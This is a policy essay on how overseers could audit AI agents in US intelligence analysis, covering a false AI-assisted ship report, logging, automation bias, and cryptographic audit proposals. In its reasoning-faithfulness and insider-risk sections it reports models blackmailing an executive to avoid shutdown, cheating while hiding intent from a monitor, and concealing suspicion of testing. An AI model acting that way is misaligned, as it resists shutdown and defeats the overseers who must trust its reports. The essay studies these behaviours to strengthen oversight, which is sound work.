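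## 2025 and 2026: AI agents in analysis and what existing checks can see

A supplier's test results can indicate how often a model makes mistakes, but an overseer investigating one mistaken report needs the agency's own record of how the model produced it. That record can be short for a chatbot that answers a single question, but it has to be much longer for an AI agent because the agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work.

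### What agencies have deployed, are building and have announced

The Pentagon has deployed agents on a large scale for unclassified work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff used a Google tool on the GenAI.mil platform to build more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. By mid-April they were running about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. Many of the popular agents draft routine staff documents, and others describe images or analyse financial data. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), says staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents by late June.

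The public knows less about classified networks. ExecutiveBiz reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with several technology companies to run their models on classified networks. Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, could not establish when the models would be available, but a policy memo published the next month described models as already running there. A model that answers questions is not necessarily an agent. Agents may have produced NGA's machine-generated products and the CIA's first AI-generated report, but neither agency has described its software in enough detail to tell.

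DIA is still building the systems its agents would need. In August 2026, it was partway through a 90-day effort to set up a platform connecting language models to internal documents and older databases. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, estimated that the agency would build agents over the following year, according to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026). He expects that within two to five years, an agent managing intelligence collection will exchange information with agents handling operations, logistics and planning.

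Other plans are vaguer. Semafor reports that the CIA wants AI "coworkers" in all its analysis software within two years. Baker, a Navy admiral at NGA, told Defense One (2026) that agents might eventually help with high-level strategic planning. No agency appears to have confirmed that an AI agent already carries out a whole analytic task on classified intelligence.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

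A mistake in spring 2026 involved simpler tools. During the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation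 to intercept the ship.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer its questions, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If the account is right, human review caught the flaw in the intelligence report, but only after the military had begun to act on it.

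The 2024 framework's ban on unlabelled machine analysis was still in force that spring, but Schuler mentions no warning to readers. The command could have argued that the rule did not apply because an analyst had asked the questions and sent out the result. An investigator would want the manifest data, the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers and some evidence of what the analyst checked. Nobody has said publicly whether those records exist.

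### One question and 200 searches

Suppose a CIA analyst asks an agent whether a foreign diplomat in Washington is preparing to defect. The agent plans to look for money troubles, family travel, disputes at work and contact with Western officials. It runs 200 searches in a few minutes, including some of messages collected under Section 702 and one that uses the name of an American friend of the diplomat. It finds that the diplomat has moved money abroad, sent his daughter to Geneva and quarrelled with his ambassador.

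The agent also retrieves a human source's report that the daughter is seriously ill and has gone to a Geneva hospital, but drops it because the file contains an old warning about the source's reliability. Its first draft gives a "roughly even chance" that the diplomat will defect. A second pass, meant to clarify the text, changes this to "likely". The analyst reads two tidy pages and approves them. If the conclusion is wrong, a CIA officer may approach a man who does not want to defect, and his own government may begin to suspect him.

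The table lists what each overseer would need to see. The last column is an inference from older systems, because no agency has published what its AI agents record.

| Step | Inspector general | FISA court | Intelligence committee | Would ordinary logs show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The question, the agent's standing instructions, the model version and the plan | Whether the plan includes looking for Americans' messages | Notice that the agency uses agents for this kind of work | The question, probably; the rest only if the designers chose to save it |
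| Search | Every search, with its database, time and responsible analyst | The search about the American friend, and the reason for it | Totals and violations | Mostly, but perhaps without separating the agent's searches from the analyst's |
| Discard | Everything the agent retrieved, and what it dropped | The dropped report, if the FBI later asks to wiretap the friend | Tests of how often agents drop important material | Perhaps the documents, but rarely the reason |
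| Draft | The source behind each claim | The source behind any claim in a wiretap application | The report, and whether a machine wrote it | The report and its citations |
| Revise | Every version, and who or what changed it | Any change that strengthened a claim in an application | Whether officials pressed for a different conclusion | Often only the final version |

Agencies are most likely to have records of the searches, because they already log searches for security and legal reasons. Even these records can be incomplete, as they were for the Dutch bulk datasets and the FBI's filter. It is also unsettled whether an agent's processing legally counts as a query. If an agent works through the analyst's account, the log may show only that the analyst ran 200 searches in four minutes.

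The discarded report is harder to find. Graves (2026) points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that an agent may select, rank and summarise the evidence before an analyst begins to reason about it. A search tool may also return only the 20 best matches. If the report about the daughter ranked 21st, the agent would not retrieve it, so a list of discarded documents would not include it. The omission could matter in court. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had left out evidence that weakened its case for wiretapping Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. FBI lawyers who relied on an AI agent's report could omit such evidence without knowing it existed.

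In April 2026 the NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). In its summary, the NSA (2026) warns that agents' opacity "makes accountability hard to trace, complicating auditing and compliance". The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and monitoring them rigorously. The guidance mainly covers cybersecurity, so it does not set out what a court or an inspector general should receive.

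### How many people it would take to check

These numbers are illustrative. If 50 analysts each give agents ten tasks a day, and each task takes 200 searches, the agents run 100,000 searches a day. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, which would require about 417 reviewers working eight-hour days. That is nearly 14 times the staff of the Dutch CTIVD.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 20 searches per task and 30 seconds for each, 11 reviewers would be enough. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of the 500 tasks instead of checking every search, the agency would need 32. In that time they could read the report and its main sources, but they would probably miss an improper search among the 200.

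Fifty analysts would assign 2,500 tasks a week, which is modest by current standards. In April 2026, Pentagon staff were already running 72 times as many agent sessions a week on unclassified networks, although many of those sessions may have involved no searching. The imagined agents would take about 36 minutes to run as many searches as the FBI recorded about Americans in all of 2025, though only some of the agents' searches would concern Americans.

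Agencies will also have more material to search. NGA's director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal 2032 (Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*).

### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Officials usually answer concerns about agents by promising that a person will check the output. Kinney distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. He would accept a person on the loop for some work but wants one in the loop for irreversible actions such as strikes. An intelligence report is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. An agency can withdraw it, but aircraft were already moving in response to the ship report before anyone examined it properly.

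In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people treat a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Some participants then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make analysts too trusting, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

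In January 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School released three experiments on chatbot use. The 1,372 participants answered puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people working alone. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the effect.

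In the Wharton research, using the chatbot made people more confident even after it had misled them, which suggests that many probably never noticed the mistake. This is more worrying for a reviewer than Defense One's (2026) summary of the research, which says that users rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The same article describes a February 2026 Princeton paper, which found that chatbots' agreeable manner gives people false confidence and reinforces what they already believe. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether a diplomat is preparing to defect has already suggested an answer, which the chatbot may then reinforce.

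Even a diligent reviewer may not improve the result. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. An agency still needs someone to answer for the report, but it should not treat that person's signature as evidence that the report is right.

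Reviewers may also have very little time. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO* reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said US forces in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets a day with the help of digital tools, whereas army doctrine still assumes one planning cell can handle 13 or 14. He also gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the higher figure may describe the busiest days. Stanley concluded that intelligence staff could not keep up by hand and that "automation is the only way forward". He may be right about the workload, but people working at that pace would have little time to open the sources behind a report.

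### Does the model's explanation match what it did?

Kinney takes a stricter view than Stanley. He told the same conference that DIA must be able to explain where information came from and how a model reached its answer, and that the agency had hesitated over some tools for this reason. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent's log can keep that text. The text would be very useful to an auditor if it reliably showed what influenced the answer.

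Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the diplomat's case, the analyst's leading question might similarly push the agent towards "likely", and its reasoning might cite only the bank transfers.

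Other experiments in 2025 were more encouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that they could use only by working through several steps, and their written reasoning nearly always included those steps. OpenAI researchers used a second model to check a coding model for cheating. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the coding model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the coding model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when a task is too hard to do without it and nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

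In 2026 Anthropic described a way to translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Graves reports that in one case Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The model's visible output did not show this. The translations are partial, and to use them an inspector general would need both the model and the developer's tools on a classified network.

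An auditor can also test an explanation by changing the evidence. If the agent logged that the hospital report made no difference, the auditor can restore the report and run the task again. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the auditor would need to repeat the test several times. The agency would have to keep the old model, its instructions and a copy of the data as it was at the time of the original run.

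### Applying Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version dates from 2015, sets the standards for American intelligence analysis. It requires analysts, among other things, to use all available sources, describe the quality of those sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain what they are unsure about. Directive 206 adds requirements for citing sources. Kinney treats both directives as binding on AI-assisted work.

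Directive 203 also assigns percentage ranges to terms for probability. A "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. The agent therefore made a stronger claim without new evidence when it revised its report for clarity. An inspector could find this by comparing the drafts, but only if the agency had kept them.

The diplomat report also breaks the standards by omitting an obvious alternative explanation, the daughter's illness, and by dropping a relevant source without saying so. A reader who has only the finished report may still think it complies, because it cites six sources accurately, describes their quality and uses an approved word for the probability. Citations list only the sources the agent used, so a reader cannot learn from them that a seventh source contradicts the other six.

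People make the same mistake. Graves recalls that Israel had many warnings before the Arab attack of October 1973, but its analysts assumed that Egypt would not fight without air superiority and discounted evidence to the contrary. Software could help by searching for alternatives that an analyst has neglected. The CIA's planned AI coworkers could also catch missing citations and vague wording. But if the model checking a draft had also written it, it might well overlook the same evidence again.

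The probability scale allows a better test. An agency could collect an agent's past reports on questions that events have since settled, and count how often its "likely" predictions came true. If only 40% did, the agency would know that the agent overstates how likely events are, whatever explanation the agent gives. The test works less well for secret matters that never get a clear answer. For example, a diplomat who stays in his job may still have been planning to leave.

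### Treating a misaligned model as an insider risk

An agent may also do something that nobody intended. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call a model misaligned if its goals, and so its actions, differ from what its developers or users wanted. They propose that agencies guard against such models much as they guard against employees who leak or sabotage. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

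US policy describes an insider threat as someone with authorised access who harms national security, knowingly or not. A model on a classified network has authorised access and could cause such harm by disclosing secrets or tampering with systems. However, most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models under adversarial conditions that resemble their jobs, then monitor them continuously in use and block harmful actions. They also want controls that limit the damage if a model evades both the tests and the monitoring, and a definition of which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

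Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic tested 16 models from various developers in similar scenarios, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave this way in real use. According to Graves, Anthropic had reduced the blackmail rate to near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the company also found signs that some of its models did not always say so when they suspected they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

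Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human personnel. An agency can copy a model and run it through thousands of trial situations, which it cannot do with an officer, but a single faulty model may be running in hundreds of agents at once. Their proposal is still useful because it would make agencies track what each agent can see and do. Graves suggests having specialist counterintelligence officers record which agents handled which data and influenced which reports. If a model later proved unreliable, the agency would know from this record which conclusions to reconsider, and an inspector general would need the same record.

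The agency's own security staff, who answer to the agency's head, would probably hold the monitoring data. During the dispute over the Senate's study of CIA interrogation, the CIA's security office read Senate investigators' emails. Inspectors general would need their own access to the data, or they would depend on the office they might have to investigate.

The memo also treats whistleblowing by a model as a possible leak. That is reasonable if an agent emails secrets to a newspaper. But if agents replace some of the analysts who could have filed an urgent complaint, agencies will have fewer people to notice illegal conduct. An agency could let an agent report suspected illegal conduct to the inspector general over a classified network, though someone would have to separate false alarms from real problems. No published US rule appears to provide for such reports.

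### Software can keep better records than people

Agents could well make analysis easier to oversee. A human analyst might skim 40 reports about the diplomat, ignore ten of them, and be unable to explain why a year later. The software that runs an agent can keep a timestamped record of every search, document and draft. Graves adds that agencies can study a model's training data, probe its internal activity, pause it and question copies of it. Software could also scan 100,000 searches for those that named an American with no recorded reason, so people would not have to read them all. Sampling would reduce the work further, and tamper-evident logs would make it harder to alter the record undetected.

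All this depends on what the agency decides to save before anything goes wrong, and the FBI apparently saved too little in the case of its filter. Complete logs cost money to store, and a spy could use them to learn what the agency wanted to know and which sources it trusted. An agency could cite either reason for deleting them early.

On 29 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked President Trump for a closed briefing on how the White House preserves staff's prompts to AI chatbots and the replies. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they also asked about contracts, security and past incidents. They were mainly concerned with reports that Trump had consulted the chatbot Grok about capturing Venezuela's president, but they also cited two military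 cases as misuse of AI.

One was the Chinese ship, and the other was a US missile strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. The evidence that AI caused the strike is weaker. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators mainly blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. Good records could help settle what part, if any, AI played.

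Raskin and Garcia asked for the briefing by 11 November. As members of the minority, they could not compel it, and it is unclear whether the White House agreed to provide it. They argue that the Presidential Records Act covers the chatbot exchanges of Trump and his staff. Agencies follow separate guidance from the National Archives, under which they should keep AI material as a record if they rely on it for decisions or official business. Each agency decides which uses meet that test. An agency could plausibly keep the final report on the diplomat and delete the earlier draft and the list of sources the agent dropped.

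## 2017 to 2026: proposals for checking secret systems without publishing them

An inspector may never notice that an agency has deleted an AI agent's first draft or altered the agent's log. Cryptographers have designed ways to expose such changes without publishing the records. Random sampling lets a small team check a large log. Lawyers have proposed new reports to Congress, more technical staff and outside testers with security clearances. Anthropic began hosting outside testers in October 2026, but the cryptographic systems for checking secret government work seem to exist only as research software.

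### Sealing a record

A cryptographic commitment lets an agency keep a file secret and later prove that the file has not changed. Software combines the file with a secret random number and computes a short string from the two. The string reveals nothing about the file. If the agency later produces the file and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the string matches. Changing one word of the file would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file that matches the original string.

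The CIA's software could send the agency's inspector general a commitment for every draft an agent wrote. In the example of the diplomat, the inspector would hold one string for the "roughly even chance" draft and another for the "likely" draft, and could demand to see both. The CIA could destroy the first draft, but it could not then open the matching commitment. The inspector would not know what was in the draft, but could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

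A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the agency sealed it, so the inspector must still trust the people who decided what to record. Commitments are a standard tool in cryptography, but no intelligence agency appears to have said that it uses them to let overseers check its AI.

### Proving that an agency followed a rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about sealed data is true without revealing the data. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that such tools can do more than transparency to keep automated decisions fair. In their design, an agency seals the rule it uses, the facts of a case and the outcome. It then publishes a proof that applying the rule to those facts gives that outcome. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to unseal all three.

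The FBI could use this method to prove that an attorney approved every search about an American in a sealed log before it was run. The public could check the proof without learning any names. But the method works only for rules that a programmer can write as an exact test, so it can't check whether an analyst had good reason to expect foreign intelligence, which is a matter of judgment.

Even simple rules leave programmers with choices to make. In a July 2025 interview with Lawfare, Deeks described an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to detect speeding in real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted and when to treat repeated speeding as one offence.

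In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. The NSA's alert list shows a related problem, because the agency could have proved that the software followed its lawyers' reading of the court's orders while still violating those orders. Someone outside the agency therefore has to approve the rule before the agency proves that it followed the rule.

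In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed using zero-knowledge proofs when the rule an agency must follow is also secret. Citizens would learn that the agency had followed a fixed rule, but they could not tell whether they would have accepted that rule.

### A public ledger for sealed court orders

American judges often seal the orders that require technology companies to hand over a suspect's data and then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, suggested a public cover sheet for each sealed order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a cryptographic version that uses a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but nobody can edit.

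1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to it, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that it stayed within the order.
4. From time to time, the courts calculate national totals. Each judge splits the figures into 12 coded shares, one for each of 12 federal appeals courts, whose computers add them up without revealing any judge's numbers.

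The public could then see whether each request matched an order, and when to ask for the order itself. The researchers cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who was accused of forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest. On this ledger, a forged order would not have matched any order that a judge had posted.

In simulations with invented data, the system was fast enough for the courts. Creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. The appeals courts' part in computing a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with particular judges, but no court appears to have adopted the system.

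The design relies on judges to post every order. It can still work if either the police force or the company is dishonest, because the other can report it. But if the two collude, they can post nothing or post matching false entries. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make anyone record real events accurately.

They suggest using the same system for the FISA court, which has complained that it has no independent way to check whether agencies obey its orders. The system would offer less protection there, because when the NSA intercepts messages abroad on its own, there may be no company to notice a missing entry.

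### Proofs about AI models

Researchers have since applied these methods to AI models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system named ZkAudit. A developer seals a model's training data and weights (the numbers set during training) and proves that training on this data produced these weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the sealed material and get answers with proofs. An intelligence service could use this to show that it had not trained a model on a dataset it was supposed to delete.

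Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the agency uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. A full proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would expose the switch, but generating it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as generating the answer.

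*DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer (tokens are short pieces of text) from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would have taken about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Newer methods are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a model of that size on a 512-token test, and 15.7 seconds for a model about a hundredth as large. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has to repeat its calculation for each token of a long answer.

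Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that cuts the time the operator needs to prepare evidence from minutes to milliseconds. The operator commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation. The auditor picks one number in the output, recalculates it from the numbers that fed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the process back to the input. In their experiments, the check never missed a substitute model that behaved very differently, but it might miss a subtle change.

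The method also reveals parts of the model. That hardly matters to an inspector general, who is already entitled to see all of it. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for people without that right, such as a Dutch inspector who wants to know whether an American partner's model passed a test.

Because full proofs take a lot of computation, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recommend them for audits on demand. The design in *ZK-SR117* (2026) comes closest to government oversight. It would let a US bank prove to its examiners that a sealed model met fair-lending measures on sealed test data, but the examiners would still have to trust that the data represented real customers. No intelligence agency is known to have tried any of these systems.

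### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can start sampling without any new cryptography. If a share *p* of logged actions break the rules, *n* random checks will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/*p* checks, which is 300 if 1% of actions break the rules and 3,000 if 0.1% do. The size of the log makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it.

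In the earlier example, checking all 100,000 of a day's searches at two minutes each required 417 reviewers. At the same rate, checking 300 would take one person ten hours, a little more than a working day. Checking 3,000 would take about 13 people one day.

If 300 random checks find no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean hundreds of improper searches a day. Random checks usually miss rare violations. If an agent made one illegal search for a senator's messages in a day, 3,000 random checks of that day's searches would have a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore check every search in the most sensitive categories and sample the rest. If they fail to recognise half the violations they see, they need twice as many checks for the same assurance.

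The result of a check can depend on who draws the sample. In 2011 the NSA selected and read the messages on which Judge Bates based his estimate. In a safer method, the agency first seals the whole day's log and a random number of its own. The inspector then announces another random number, and software combines the two numbers to choose the entries, so neither side can steer the choice.

Sampling a query log cannot reveal searches that were never logged. Searches made through the FBI's filter were not recorded as queries, so an auditor could have read the entire log and missed them. To find them, the auditor would have needed a record from another part of the system, such as a list of the messages the database had supplied. Messages that matched no logged query would have pointed to the filter, provided that the database kept such a list and the auditor knew the database existed.

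### Deeks's remedies

Deeks, who described the double black box, wants Congress to pass a framework law on national security AI. The president would have to personally approve the most dangerous uses, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. According to Patel, the plan also includes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee on AI, and an expert oversight board.

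Requiring the president's approval would establish who had accepted the risk, and requiring notice would ensure that someone outside the executive branch knew about it. Presidents have followed similar rules for covert action for decades, but not for AI. Overseers would have to trust officials to identify the dangerous uses. Deeks told Lawfare that she mainly means tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. A model that ranks intercepted messages would probably not qualify, although it could cause a serious warning to go unread.

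Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, objected that these remedies might reveal what the agency keeps secret but not how the model works. Deeks conceded that they probably could not reveal the model's workings directly. But officials who expect Congress to ask why a system chose a target have a reason to want a system that explains its choices, and Congress could withhold money until a system reached a set level of accuracy. The accuracy condition seems more useful because, as Deeks also warned, a system can invent a plausible explanation.

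Deeks expects little from the courts and more from allies, who sometimes see classified American systems and could refuse to cooperate with ones they consider unlawful. The proposed expert board could examine secret programmes from inside the executive branch. Patel notes that the existing privacy board had begun to do this for AI, with a report on facial recognition at airports. But a president could remove the new board's members as easily as Trump removed the privacy board's, unless the courts allowed Congress to protect them from dismissal.

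Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices and have those offices report directly to the committees. Chief AI officers currently both promote AI and check that it is safe. Patel suggests separating the two jobs, though she warns that this could leave the safety staff with little influence.

### Technical staff for the committees

Most aides on the intelligence committees cover a particular agency and have to understand everything it does. An article in Just Security proposes assigning them to subjects instead, as some committees already do. An aide who specialised in AI could compare the CIA's testing with the NSA's and notice an evasive answer, but would still depend on the agencies for data. The article also recommends holding closed briefings on the most important AI projects twice a year and reviving the Office of Technology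 Assessment, which gave Congress impartial advice on science until 1995.

The same article argues that oversight is already too detailed. Agencies provide hundreds of reports and briefings a year, many of them about cost and schedules, yet the committees still do not feel informed. The article proposes that the committees act more like a company's board and concentrate on strategy and risk. Agencies would also talk informally with the committees, on the understanding that nobody would later use these conversations to reprimand the agencies.

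The criticism of schedules is fair, because an AI project can miss a deadline and still produce something useful. But overseers have often discovered abuses by examining details. Two Senate aides read CIA cables for months and learned from them how the agency had treated prisoners. A committee that left such details to the agency would probably not have found out. An informal briefing that nobody may cite later is also a poor basis for holding anyone responsible.

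### Outside testers with inside access

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

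Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An intelligence agency might give similar reasons for secrecy. Instead, Anthropic lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported a narrower kind of outside testing, in which independent teams examine early versions of a model before release. The teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as deception or offensive cybersecurity.

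An earlier METR assessment of Anthropic shows what access to private evidence can reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public could not have learned how close the figure was from Anthropic's public report alone, but still had to trust METR's account of the private evidence.

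An intelligence agency could give cleared testers accounts on its classified network and let them choose their own tasks. The testers would send full results to the inspector general and the committees and publish a short summary. Their tests would measure how often a system made mistakes on those tasks. Overseers would have to trust the testers' skill and trust the agency to supply the version its analysts used. There is some precedent, since Dutch inspectors already search their intelligence services' systems themselves. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

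### Incident reports and public summaries

An incident-reporting rule would require an agency to tell its inspector general and the committees whenever AI contributed to a serious mistake or a near miss. The false report about the Chinese ship would have qualified. Each notice would identify the model, the question, the answer and the person who noticed the problem, so that an inspector could see whether the same model had failed elsewhere. Government lawyers already report violations to the FISA court in a similar way. The rule should cover confident wrong answers as well as security breaches, the main concern of the Senate's 2027 bill.

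Staff may not notice a mistake or may prefer not to admit it. Under Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan for AI companies, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), embedded evaluators would also report incidents. Cleared testers at an agency could have the same duty.

Patel suggests informing the public through unclassified summaries of agencies' AI inventories and a declassification review of important FISA court opinions on AI. The rescinded 2024 memorandum required AI oversight officials to write annual reports and publish as much of them as practicable. However, the executive branch can miss declassification deadlines, as it did with the March 2026 opinion on filters.

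A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. An inspector who had read both the summary and the full document could state publicly whether the summary was fair. METR (2026) had a similar role in reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. It promised to publish another review if changes in the company's revised public version materially affected METR's opinions.

### Leaks, cost, delay and capture

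Each additional tester could leak secrets, as Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, did. An agency can reduce this risk by limiting each tester to a few systems. Cryptographic commitments add little risk, because some types conceal their contents even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but their timing can still reveal information. Frankle and colleagues point out that criminals in a quiet district might change their behaviour if they saw that a local judge had approved surveillance. They suggest letting judges post commitments anonymously as members of a larger group. An intelligence agency could send its commitments only to the FISA court, which would keep their timing secret but prevent the public from checking them.

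Full cryptographic proofs still take too much computation to cover everything an agency's models do, but that is not a good reason to reject the other proposals. A dozen reviewers could check a useful sample of the models' work, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR began with six people.

Agencies also fear that checks will delay operations. Sealing logs is automatic, and sampling and incident reports come after the event, so none of these needs to delay an operation. Requiring presidential approval would cause delay, which is a reason to reserve it for the most dangerous uses. Congress could also allow an exception for emergencies, as it does for covert action.

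Capture is harder to prevent. A month before METR's team moved into Anthropic, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges thinks that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the rules on accountants' independence would disqualify many of METR's staff. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

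METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* answers part of this objection. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Neither answer addresses friendships or the power to end the arrangement.

Congress could give testers at intelligence agencies a legal right of access, which would be stronger than a company's promise. The executive branch would still control the testers' security clearances, so it could end a tester's job by revoking the clearance. The law could require an agency to explain any suspended clearance to the intelligence committees. Testers could also rotate between agencies before they became too close to the people they assess.

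### Which failure each proposal could prevent

Past oversight failed when nobody understood the system, when people who knew the truth did not pass it on, when overseers could not act on what they knew, or when the agency controlled the evidence. Most of the proposals would give overseers better information, so few would have helped Ron Wyden, who already had the facts but could not publish them.

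| Proposal | Failure it could prevent | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | The agency changes or destroys evidence unnoticed | The agency never records the event |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Officials wrongly report that they followed an exact rule | The agency proves compliance with the wrong rule |
| Random sampling | Officials do not know about, or do not report, common violations | The violations are rare or missing from the log |
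| Presidential approval and notice | Officials keep a dangerous use from Congress | Officials decide that the use is not dangerous enough to count |
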